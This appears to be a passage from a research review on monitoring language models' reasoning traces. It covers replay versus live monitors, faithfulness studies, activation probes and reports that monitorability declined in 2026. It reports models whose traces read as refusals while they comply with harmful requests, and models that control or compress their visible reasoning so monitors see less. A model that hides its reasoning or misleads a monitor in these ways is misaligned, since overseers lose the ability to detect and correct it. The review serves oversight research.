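At this point, a live monitor could reasonably assign the line to the final phase, where expressions of confidence belong. The model then sets up an equation and checks the answer again, and ReTrace labels the line as verification. Its rules require each phase to be an unbroken block of lines, with the final answer last, so a line followed by more checking can't belong to the final phase.

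The difference would not affect TRACES, which counts Verification and Final Conclusion as the same class. Stopping at this line would also have produced the correct answer. The mistake would matter in a trace where the next check found an error.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, measured how much later steps help an error checker. GPRM is a process reward model that reads the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and everything that follows. The checker placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look like errors until the reasoning model builds on them.

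On ProcessBench, removing the later steps lowered the F1 score of a 4B version of GPRM from 72.3 to 56.3. A live monitor would probably lose less, because the researchers apparently trained this checker with later steps and tested it without them. GenPRM, a 7B checker that never sees later steps, scored 74.3 on the same benchmark, as high as the best 4B version of GPRM. A larger model may therefore make up for not seeing later steps.

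A live system can also simulate hindsight by having the model finish the trace from the current step. When Zhang and colleagues did this for eight candidate steps at a time, token use rose by 72% and run time by 42%, while average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 55.0%. A simulated ending may differ from the one the model would otherwise have written.

Researchers can legitimately use hindsight when labelling solutions to train or grade a monitor. In one prompt from *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), the labeller receives the correct answer and the whole faulty solution, and must find the first mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses a flaw in automatic labelling, which can credit a wrong step because the model later fixes it and reaches the right answer. A language model reads the rest of the solution and withdraws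 the credit if the success depended on revising that step. A monitor trained on such labels can still work from the prefix alone, but the labeller's accuracy does not show how accurate the monitor is.

### When replay is valid

Replay lets researchers test any number of monitors and thresholds on one stored trace, as Belkhiter and colleagues did in their main TRACES experiments.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) also used replay to test *EAT*. After each paragraph, EAT appends the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token. It stops the model when this value has settled. The researchers generated and saved one long trace per question, then worked out where each of 40 thresholds would have cut it. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT saved 12–22% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

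Replay is valid for a rule that only stops the model. The decision to stop at step i depends on the question and s₁, …, sᵢ, and the monitor doesn't influence the model before then. A live run would therefore produce the same prefix, or one drawn from the same distribution if the software can't reproduce the model's random choices exactly. EAT's extra marker doesn't change this, because it is used only in a side calculation and never becomes part of the trace. The forced answer does need a new call to the model, because the stored trace doesn't contain it.

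The same argument covers a monitor that only alerts a person, as long as the person doesn't intervene. It fails as soon as the monitor gives feedback. If the monitor inserts a message f after step i, the next step comes from

P(sᵢ₊₁ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ, f)

while the stored trace contains a sample from

P(sᵢ₊₁ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

In the baker example, a warning after the false sum might have led to the same correction, a new approach or a new mistake, and researchers can't tell which from the stored trace. They can still replay the trace to find where the monitor would first intervene. To find out what would happen next, they have to generate new continuations from that point with the monitor's message included. If the model is an agent, they also have to restore its files and tools to their state at that point.

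The choice of questions can also skew replay results. For GPQA-Diamond, Wang, McInerney and colleagues reported savings only on questions that the model eventually answered correctly at least 80% of the time. On the full set, EAT didn't improve efficiency, largely because its signal often never stabilizes for questions the model can't solve. In live use, there is no way to tell in advance which questions to exclude.

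Replaying a finished trace doesn't show how long a live run would take, even when the text is the same. Wang, McInerney and colleagues therefore ran a small streaming test with Claude 3.7, which exposed its reasoning. A local 4B model read the text as it arrived and calculated the entropy itself, so this version of EAT needs no access to the reasoning model's internals. Each calculation took far less time than the next 100 or so tokens took to arrive. On the first three AIME 2025 questions, stopping where EAT indicated would have saved at least a minute per question.

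### Predicted and measured run times

TRACES offers a rare chance to compare replay with live runs. Belkhiter and colleagues first predicted the run time from their stored traces as a sum of three parts:

r = r_stop + r_class + r_answer

These are the times needed to write the trace up to the stopping point, classify its steps and produce the forced answer. They measured the last two and estimated the first from the number of tokens N, using a straight line, r_stop ≈ aN + b, fitted to complete runs. They later built a live version and timed it on MATH500. Each table cell gives the predicted saving in run time, followed by the measured saving.

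| Model | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B DeepSeek | 23%, 34% | 37%, 18% | 52%, 55% | 67%, 61% | 76%, 72% |
| 14B DeepSeek | 21%, 27% | 37%, 38% | 53%, 40% | 66%, 54% | 78%, 65% |
| QwQ-32B | 37%, 41% | 54%, 59% | 73%, 68% | 85%, 75% | 94%, 80% |

TRACES saved time in every live run, and Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that the live results confirm their estimates. The size of the saving is less predictable. At a threshold of 0.5, all three models saved more time than predicted, and at 0.8 and 0.9 they all saved less.

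Some of these differences may be due to chance. The predictions average five random seeds, while the live runs used only one. Even without monitoring, average run times in the two sets differ by 5% to 7%. The 14B model's six-point gap at 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that replay underestimates the saving.

The largest gap, for the 8B model at 0.6, comes from an unexplained drop in speed. In that run the model wrote 28.2 tokens per second, compared with 38 to 42 at the other thresholds. At the speed of the 0.5 run, it would have needed about 55 seconds per problem instead of 78, and the saving would have been more than 40%. Another program using the same hardware could cause such a drop, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

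The 14B model also slowed down, from 28.6 tokens per second without monitoring to 21 or 22 at thresholds of 0.7 and above. A prediction based on unmonitored runs can't include this slowdown. QwQ-32B did not slow down, so its gap at 0.9 must have another cause. Its predicted reasoning time was 11.7 seconds, enough for about 220 tokens at the live speed, but the live runs averaged 1,201 tokens. A line fitted to complete traces probably underestimates the time for much shorter ones.

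The replay and the live version also differ in how many tokens they use. For the 8B model, with the same seed and benchmark, the replay used an average of 962 tokens at a threshold of 0.9, while the live version used 1,169. At 0.5, the replay used 2,850 and the live version 2,768. Forced answers can't explain these differences, since they add at most 100 tokens and the live count was lower at 0.5. The live program may have split the steps differently, or the model may have made different random choices. Replay is valid in principle for a rule like TRACES, but only a live run can show whether the two programs do the same thing.

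### A test plan

A researcher can do most of the testing on stored traces and save the expensive live runs for the end:

1. Split the data by problem, so that all traces of one problem go into the same set: training, calibration or test.
2. Give the monitor only the question and the prefix. Withhold the final answer, the total length and any position expressed as a share of the finished trace.
3. Fix the threshold and the alarm rule on the calibration problems, then run the test set once.
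4. Report detection delay, first-alarm accuracy and trace-level false alarms.
5. Run the monitor live without letting it act, then repeat the test with its interventions switched on.

The first rule matters because a monitor can otherwise learn which problems are hard. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses to GPQA's main set. Because that set has only 448 questions, many responses must share a question. They split the responses 4:1 into training and test sets but don't mention keeping responses to the same question in the same set.

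To check whether later text is affecting the verdicts, a researcher can run the monitor on a complete trace and on a copy cut off at a random step. If the monitor is deterministic and uses no later text, its verdicts on the steps before the cut will be identical in both runs.

Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents a subtler kind of hindsight, in which an operator uses the test answers to choose it. Belkhiter and colleagues report several thresholds for each test set, which is useful for showing the trade-off, but an operator who picks the best of them is using this hindsight and should expect somewhat worse results on new problems.

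Let e be the first faulty step in a trace and a the step at which the monitor first raises the alarm. First-alarm accuracy is the share of faulty traces in which a = e. Detection delay is a − e for alarms at or after the error, and researchers should also report it in tokens and seconds. Before measuring the false alarm rate, researchers have to decide whether a trace with a corrected error counts as sound, since a monitor that flags the error and one that waits for the correction may both be working correctly.

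A single figure is not enough to describe a monitor's performance. In an invented example with 100 faulty traces, a monitor raises the alarm at the right step in 60, an average of four steps late in 15, and too early in 10. It misses the other 15. Its first-alarm accuracy is 60%. Its average delay is only 0.8 steps, because the average includes only the 75 traces with an alarm at or after the error.

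The live test begins with the monitor running but unable to act. The text should then match the replay apart from random variation, so any systematic difference in the alarms points to a fault in either the live or the replay program. This run also shows whether the monitor keeps up with the model and how much time any pauses add. The researcher then lets the monitor act and compares final accuracy and run time with unmonitored runs on the same problems and hardware. Both sets of runs use several seeds, and the researcher times stopped and uninterrupted runs separately.

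## What the written steps leave out

A monitor can pass all of these tests and still read only what the model writes. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. A trace can be correct, relevant and easy to follow without being faithful. For example, a model might reach an answer almost immediately and then write a long derivation that doesn't affect it. Researchers look for such cases by comparing the text at each point with evidence from inside the model.

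### Three readings of the same prefix

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to predict a model's final answer from the same prefixes:

- A probe read the model's activations.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- A text-only monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the option the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

The experiments tested the 671B DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started much lower and rose gradually.

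The table compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. Zero means they rose at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues describe reasoning as "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing although a probe can already predict its answer with high confidence. In one history question, the probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a question about Python code, by contrast, the probe favoured the Python 2 answer until step 38, when the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

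Changes of direction in the text, such as a written "wait", are some evidence of real uncertainty, but they also occur when the probe's confidence stays high. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The researchers found that neither the words nor the internal change consistently came first.

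Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions. The monitor had to answer "N/A" until the text pointed to an option, even if the question was easy enough for anyone to guess the model's choice. The experiment measures how much the text has revealed so far, which is less than an outsider could predict from the question and the text together.

### Timing at each step

Li and colleagues compared the text with the activations at every step, testing nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They read the activations with a *logit lens*, which converts them into token probabilities before the model has finished its computation. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. A separate program checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far.

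This gives two yes-or-no signals per step, and they matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Two signals that each switched on once, at unrelated random points in the trace, would match on two-thirds of steps on average, so by this crude standard the 61.9% average shows no link between the two signals. Agreement depended heavily on the benchmark. It was 91.6% for a 7B DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, but only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. A 32B DeepSeek model solved 98.3% of the ProsQA problems even though its two signals agreed on only 32.9% of steps.

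Training a model to reason had no consistent effect on agreement. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek's models with the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek built them from. Agreement in DeepSeek's models was 10.6 points lower at 32B, 5.6 points higher at 14B and almost the same at 7B. Most of the drop at 32B came from one benchmark.

Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatches into five types. The most common, with 58.0% of 168,302 detections, was a step at which the two signals disagreed but the internal one barely changed. They interpret most of these steps as text that the model writes after it has committed to an answer. Two experiments support this:

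- Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference well within chance.
- Cutting the trace at such a step gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

The 58.0% is a share of detections, not of all steps, and about two-thirds of the mismatched steps triggered more than one detector. The internal signal tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a commitment to a wrong one, and it may miss answers several tokens long. The text check can switch on too early, because a model may mention the correct option while still weighing all four.

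### A boundary in the middle of the trace

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the moment of commitment by answer forcing. They cut each trace after every sentence, added a phrase that makes the model answer, and recorded pᵢ, the probability of its most likely next token after sentence i. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise:

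Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The rise is usually sudden. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where it occurred depended mainly on the model. Across four benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science, a 26B Gemma model often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B reached it after 43–68%.

The reasoning before the boundary appears to contribute to the final answer. Models often favoured one or more other answers before reaching their final one, and these intermediate answers tended to be the same across separate attempts at the same problem. GPT-OSS-20B's traces with intermediate answers were more than twice as long as those without.

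Scalena and colleagues tested the text on both sides of the boundary by altering some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces and forcing a new answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer if altered before the boundary | Same answer if altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the later text, the model could still read the intact reasoning that led to its answer. When they altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary, leaving the model with only the altered part. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling that text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no causal influence.

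The two studies disagree about how much a question's difficulty matters. Boppana and colleagues found much more performative reasoning on easy questions, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task. This may be because Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning added little confidence. These are probably the questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the widest gap.

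### What a commitment reading can't settle

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but not that the model uses this information or that the answer is final. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues removed the component of the activations that points towards the correct answer. This changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases, so the signal does affect the output under some conditions. The 55% figure comes from one 32B model on 20 questions, at the strongest of several settings.

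Answer forcing has a different weakness, because the forcing phrase pushes a model to choose when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. Scalena and colleagues say their results concern the answer a model would give if forced to answer at a given point. Wang and Zhu found that free continuations can also reach the correct answer much earlier than forced answers do, so the outcome may be predictable well before the boundary that answer forcing measures.

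Text after the boundary can also be useful without changing the answer. A proofreader who finds no errors leaves the page as it was, but the check was still worth making. To establish that a model's checks do nothing, researchers would have to show that the checks also leave wrong answers unchanged.

### Predicting an unsafe answer

These studies concern the timing of an answer, but oversight depends more on whether a monitor can tell from the trace what the model is about to do.

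In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on science and mathematics had weakened the models' safety training, so they sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Each monitor had to predict whether the model would comply. The reasoning traces were often misleading. In one, the model noted that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

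The researchers' probe is a simple linear classifier that reads the activations at the end of each sentence. After training on 100 labelled examples, it achieved a higher F1 score on 60 test traces than seven computer science graduate students and GPT-4.1, which saw the same examples. The students who studied the examples did worse than those who didn't. Interviews suggested that they had picked up irrelevant cues, such as the length of the trace.

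The next table gives F1 scores, in per cent, from the larger tests. They measure how well each method identified the responses that turned out to be safe, which were the minority. The text methods were a small prompted model (GPT-4.1-nano), a trained text classifier and ready-made classifiers for harmful content.

| Reasoning model | Benchmark | Guessing | Best text method | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
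| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 33.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| 8B DeepSeek | StrongReject | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

The probe has the highest F1 in every row, but its lead is small for the DeepSeek model. A harmful-content classifier ranked that model's responses better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 61.1 compared with the probe's 54.2.

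The probe also worked on unfinished traces. For s1.1-7B, its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 at the end, so much of the forecast came from the request alone. After 30 to 40 sentences, a probe could predict, with an F1 of 50 to 60, the response the model would give 50 sentences later. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction takes about half of the trace.

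Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, repeated the comparison with other text judges and seven models, six of them newer. They found that a probe needs to combine activations from many tokens. Their best method applies a learned transformation to each token's activations and keeps the highest value so far in every dimension:

zₜ = max(z₁, …, zₜ)

The result depends only on the prefix, so the probe can run live and produce a *trajectory*, a score updated at every token. The table shows how well each method ranked harmful responses above safe ones (AUROC, in per cent, where guessing gives 50).

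| Reasoning model | Best of three text judges | Probe on the last token | Probe on the whole prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.3 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8 | 91.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.1 | 71.2 | 93.4 |

For two of these four models, a probe on the last token did worse than the best text judge, so access to activations is not enough by itself. The whole-prefix probes did better throughout, but some of their advantage may come from training on labelled examples of the same model's behaviour, while the judges were general-purpose language models.

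The probes do less well on the cases that text monitors miss. In 3–12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, the trace looked safe but the response was harmful. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the probes caught only about 40% of these.

Mathematical errors were harder to predict. Whole-prefix probes scored 66–76 on MATH and 31–76 on GSM8K. A classifier that used the shape of the trajectory came close to its best performance after 5% of the trace, whereas predictions of harmful responses kept improving as the trace grew. The model has probably not made most of its mistakes by the 5% point, so the classifier may be detecting that the problem is hard for the model. The loop counts from TRACES may also reflect this difficulty.

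### What a probe costs

A probe needs a continuous record of the model's activations, which only the model's developer or someone running an open-weights model can obtain. It also has to be trained on activations from the model it will monitor, because the same activation values mean different things in different models.

Collecting training data is the easier part. Chan and colleagues' probe worked when trained on as few as 50 examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues placed existing labelled texts in a template and got nearly the same accuracy as when they generated and labelled new traces.

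But probes can fail badly on unfamiliar data. A probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 86.2 on requests like those in its training data but 30.7 on another safety dataset, much worse than guessing. Chrabąszcz and colleagues raised the lower score to 93.3 by training a small second classifier on trajectories from the new dataset. An operator would need labelled examples from the new setting to notice the failure or fix it this way.

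### The case for reading the text

Operators without access to activations have to choose between reading the trace and judging the model by its actions and answers alone. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the trace can be far more effective. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures this on a large set of tests, with GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor. Its score is the product of two rates:

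score = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases passed)

A monitor that flags everything passes no negative cases and scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases scores 0.81. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehavior is, so when misbehavior is rare, most of a high-scoring monitor's flags may still be false alarms.

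Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The monitor also did better when it could ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind the replies. Asking questions takes time, so this suits investigations and paused actions better than live monitoring.

The argument of Korbak and colleagues that long serial reasoning has to use the trace as working memory helps to explain why it might be easier to monitor. Suppose that each layer performs one operation per token and a task requires k operations, each of which depends on the one before. A model with L layers then has to write at least

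k / L

tokens along the way. With 60 layers and 1,000 operations, the minimum is 17 tokens. On a hard enough task, some intermediate results must therefore pass through the text.

The argument has limits. Seventeen tokens is a tiny part of a typical trace, so a model can depend on some of its text while the rest has no effect. The tokens that carry the result also need not explain it in a way a reader can understand. Looped layers weaken the requirement further. If the model in the example ran through its layers four times for each token, it could perform 240 operations per token and would need only five tokens.

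The experimental evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. Boppana and colleagues found that the text lagged the probe much less on harder questions. Larger models' answers were also easier to read at the start of the trace, as expected if larger models can do more of the reasoning without writing it down. Li and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because written reasoning tended to improve accuracy more on tasks where the two signals agreed less (a correlation of −0.42). But this result depended heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant.

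Even on a hard task, the argument covers only computations that are too long for a single pass. Deciding whether to refuse a request may be a short computation, even when the trace is long. This could be why Chan and colleagues' text monitors predicted refusals so poorly, even though the models had written hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

### Visible reasoning in late 2026

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Reasoning text is part of that evidence, and the outlook for it worsened during 2026.

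The news was still fairly good in March, when OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their traces, even when told that a monitor was reading them. Because it is hard to measure whether a model would deliberately mislead a monitor, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* instead tests how well models follow explicit instructions about the trace while solving a real task. One instruction was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning.

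OpenAI reported that leading models succeeded in controlling their own reasoning, for example by avoiding a word, 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a wider range, from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1%, for the underlying study of over 14,000 tasks and more than 13 models. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with further training after the initial stage. Low rates are reassuring for text-only monitoring, although a model's failure to avoid a word doesn't prove that the rest of its trace is faithful.

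By November, OpenAI was more pessimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability, a model's control over its trace and its ability to solve problems without one. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control. In March, further training had seemed to reduce control, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. Some changes of architecture and lower *perplexity* in the base model, the model before any training to reason, improved reasoning without a trace.

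Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new base model. If lower perplexity makes written reasoning less necessary, ordinary progress will make monitoring harder, even without any attempt to hide the reasoning. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models that are harder to monitor through their traces.

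draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a trace. The post asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't mean that text will stop mattering on every task. A better base model can also do more with a trace, so its hardest tasks may still require written work. But a task that forced last year's model to reason in writing may not force the next one to.

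In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra, the model with looped layers, did less of its reasoning in visible text. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, co-authored by OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked developers to report changes of this kind. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes an acknowledgement in the model's system card that monitorability had decreased. It adds that OpenAI relies on monitoring Astra's traces for key evidence that the model is safe. A less informative trace would weaken that evidence, because a monitor that finds nothing wrong in it has checked less of the reasoning.

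The concern goes beyond one company. Drawing on the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute had warned of such a decline in May. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so the decline matters most to a system that relies on the reasoning alone.

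Operators can now track changes in monitorability more easily. OpenAI has released code and data for its monitorability tests and added results for several earlier models, including GPT-5 and o3, to their system cards. An operator could run the public tests on each new version of an open model before relying on an existing monitor for it.

### Rewarding informative traces

Developers might be able to reverse some of the decline through training. Rewarding traces that a monitor approves could teach a model to write whatever gets approved, a danger that Korbak and colleagues warned about. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) instead propose a training stage that uses no monitor or labels and rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output.

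They measure this with *mutual information*. For a question q, a trace C and an output Y, one standard form is

I(C; Y | q) = H(Y | q) − H(Y | C, q)

The first H is the uncertainty about the output given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace. If a model refuses a certain request half the time, someone who sees only the request has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse. A trace that always makes the response clear in advance provides the whole bit, while one that reads the same whether the model refuses or complies provides none.

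Bakker, Anwar and two co-authors first tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their traces less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The method made all three more monitorable. In models without this problem, it also made text monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses, and made the traces more relevant to the final answers.

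This result is promising because it targets the weakness that Chan and colleagues found, a trace that doesn't indicate what the model will do. But a trace can predict an output without explaining it. A model could score well by ending every trace with an announcement such as "I will refuse", whatever led to the refusal. That announcement would also come too late to save much time or let a live monitor step in early.

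### Which judgement depends most on faithful text

Tagging a step by type depends least on faithfulness, because the tag describes only the words. "Let me check: 22 + 50 = 72" is a verification even if the model settled on its answer long before. Unfaithful text may even suit early stopping, since an operator can most safely cut checks that don't affect the answer. The risk comes from drawing conclusions from the tag. TRACES assumes that repeated checking means the model has an answer, and that link can vary between models.

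Judging whether a step is sound also starts from the text. An incorrect sum is wrong whatever the activations contain, and a customer who will read or reuse the working needs to know about it. Faithfulness becomes important when the operator wants to know whether the error affected the answer. In the earlier experiments with models derived from DeepSeek-R1, many correct answers followed an error that the model never corrected in writing, so the written error had not determined the result.

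Forecasting depends most on faithful text, because the monitor uses the words as evidence of something that hasn't happened yet. Forecasting wrong answers in mathematics depends on it less, because the length and shape of a trace carry some information even if individual steps don't determine the result. Harmful responses are harder to forecast, since the trace may contain a convincing refusal just before the model complies. Operators with access to activations have good reason to add a probe for this purpose. Without that access, they should treat a reassuring trace as weak evidence and check the answer or action before it takes effect.
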